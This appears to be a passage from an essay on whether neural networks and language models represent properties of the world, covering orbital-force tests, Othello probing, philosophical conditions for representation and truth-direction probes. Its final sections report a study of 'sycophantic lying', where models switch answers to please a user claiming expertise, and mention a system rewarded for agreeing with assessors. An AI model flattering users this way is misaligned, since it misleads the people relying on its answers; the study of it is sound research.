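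The comparison was not entirely fair, because nobody could work out the full force on a planet from positions alone. Doubling a planet's mass doubles the force on it but hardly changes its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. The resulting formula was still wrong when they repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do affect how both bodies move, so the missing masses can't explain all of these failures.

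They also gave three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems, with the true force at 10 of 450 moments in each. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. The test was small, and they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so it is weak evidence even about those models.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

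Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure partly on how Vafa's group presented the positions. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear prediction of a coordinate from its token had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't calculate distances or forces.

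They therefore supplied the coordinates directly, adding noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could recover the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). In effect, the network had learned Kepler's method when given a long history and Newton's when given a short one.

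The long history also gave more accurate predictions. Training a network to predict as accurately as possible can therefore lead it to use the ellipse instead of the force, because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

Liu and colleagues explain well why Vafa's network failed, but their own success is more limited. The sun's pull at a given distance was the same in every orbit they used, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also tested whether a probe could find the force in the network's activity. A network could pass that test without relying on force when it learns something new, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested for.

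### A game board recovered from the moves

The best-known positive result comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the discs they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello games. The network received only the list of moves, but a probe could recover from its activity what was on each square. Li's group then altered the activity so that the recovered board had a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even though the transcript hadn't changed. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

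Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello networks generalise by board. They assigned 0 or 1 to board positions at random, trained a network further on a few examples, and repeated this 100 times. A network that generalises by board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

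The trained network tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for telling different boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves. When Vafa's group trained networks to draw the board, they often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged. This makes sense because during training the network used the board only to predict moves.

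But when they used a larger set of examples to train transformers to identify which player had more discs on the board, the one already trained to predict Othello moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one that wasn't. The earlier training had evidently given it information about the board that it could use for another task, even if it didn't rely on the whole board when it had only a few examples.

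### What would count as representing the property

Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that part of a language model's activity represents a property.

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe establishes only the first condition. To test the second, researchers can alter the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. Li's group did this with the Othello board. The altered activity also met the third condition, because the network behaved as if a disc were somewhere it wasn't.

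Ying and colleagues shifted the activity of Llama-3.1-8B along different truth directions and measured the effect on its answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5 per cent on average, while the general truth direction lowered them by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the researchers suspect the general direction mixes factual truth with other things. They suggest it may be useful for monitoring a model even if the model makes little use of it.

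Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four similar conditions, which are meant to be jointly sufficient, and takes no position on whether they are also necessary. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. By "robust" Yetman means that the behaviour would survive small changes in the circumstances. Information here is mutual information,

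I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half of a set of statements are true, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each. A direction that sorts them correctly 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both groups, reduces this to about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information. A direction that registered whether the city and country go together could carry just as much about plain sentences, which is why the condition about robust behaviour matters. Adding a "not" would quickly expose that cue.

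Unlike the philosopher Nicholas Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto upside down will get lost, but they are still using a map.

Yetman mainly argues against the view that language models only memorise text and look up what usually comes next, with some randomness. He says this can't explain some of what they do, and concludes that representations partly drive their behaviour. Simple look-up can't explain how the Othello networks almost always chose legal moves in games that weren't in their training data. They might instead have combined many rules of thumb, each covering a few squares, and other researchers have found signs of this in an Othello network. Such rules could still produce a state that represents part of the board.

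Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a language model represents things in the world or only features of text. This is the distality problem, and Harding's conditions don't solve it either. When researchers alter the activity of an Othello network, the result is consistent with that activity representing either "there is a white disc here" or "these moves may come next".

### Borrowing concepts from people

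In *Sharing our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin asks how a system that deals only with text could have concepts of anything else. His answer relies on deference, as when someone leaves it to experts to say which animals are skunks.

1. What a person's concept refers to can depend on the community they learned it from, and not only on what they can recognise.
2. People can acquire such concepts through language, without ever encountering the thing.
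3. A chatbot also exchanges language with that community.
4. So having no senses doesn't by itself prevent a chatbot from sharing our concepts.

Butlin thinks this works for some chatbots but not for language models such as GPT-3 (2020), because a system has to perform tasks that concern skunks before it can represent them. A language model's only task is to continue a text, so its success depends on which words come next and not on any animal. A chatbot that helps people do something in the world, however, can fail at its task because of how the world is.

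The objection is strong against a system trained only to predict text, but many later models have further training. If developers reward a model when the program it writes runs, the model's success depends on more than how closely the program resembles others. If they reward it when people like its answers, its task may be only to please those people, just as the imaginary SmartCredit was rewarded for agreeing with human assessors. Whether a model has the right tasks therefore depends on its training, and two chatbots that look the same to a user could differ in this respect.

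Cappelen and Dever, who also base content on factors outside the system, argue that existing theories of this type are modelled too closely on human beings, and that philosophers should make them more abstract before applying them to machines. A more abstract theory would help with deference, because it is unclear what counts as deferring in a language model. A child who defers about skunks accepts correction from people who know about skunks, but a chatbot that accepts every correction defers to any user, including those who know nothing about the subject.

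### Changing the weight of a cue within a conversation

Users can't normally change a model's weights, but everything they type affects the activity those weights produce. A model could therefore discount a misleading cue within a single conversation, as Keil's older children discounted the skunk's stripe after hearing about the operation.

A simple example gives a standard for judging whether this happens. Suppose the probability of a leak is 50 per cent before two independent detectors give conflicting readings. Detector A, which is right 90 per cent of the time, indicates a leak, and detector B, which is right 80 per cent of the time, indicates none. The odds of a leak are then 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of about 69 per cent. If the user explains that A is broken and its readings are random, the odds fall to 1 × 1/4, a probability of 20 per cent. A model that reweighs its cues should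 change its estimate by about this much, and should still trust A in conversations that don't mention a fault.

The recent probing experiments didn't test this directly, but some come close. As Poulis and colleagues report, Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that placing a premise before a statement can change a probe's output for that statement, but that sentences which should have made no difference often changed it too. The models evidently responded to earlier text, but not selectively enough. Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing a model to judge whether a statement was correct altered the truth directions and could make probes transfer better between factual tasks.

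Ying and colleagues' results are more ambiguous. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then repeated the questions with an invented user who claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as "sycophantic lying". Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected it poorly, scoring 0.62 on the 70B Llama chat model, compared with 0.74 on the version before chat training. The researchers conclude that chat training moves this type of lying further from other falsehoods in the model's activity.

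But an expert's opinion is evidence, and someone who changes their answer after hearing it isn't necessarily lying. If a model had really revised its estimate, its new answer would register as true in the same way as the answers it had kept, so a truth probe would score about 0.5. The experiment treats the model's first answer as its belief throughout, so the results can't distinguish a model that goes along with the user from one that gives weight to the user's expertise.

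A further message could help to separate the two. Suppose the user admits inventing the doctorate but still prefers the same answer. A model that had relied on the expertise should return to its first answer, while one that simply goes along with users would not be expected to. Experimenters would also need to avoid words such as "unreliable", because a model might have learned to ignore anything described that way. With the leak detectors, they could say only that detector A had shown the same reading for a month, including a week when it was in a drawer.
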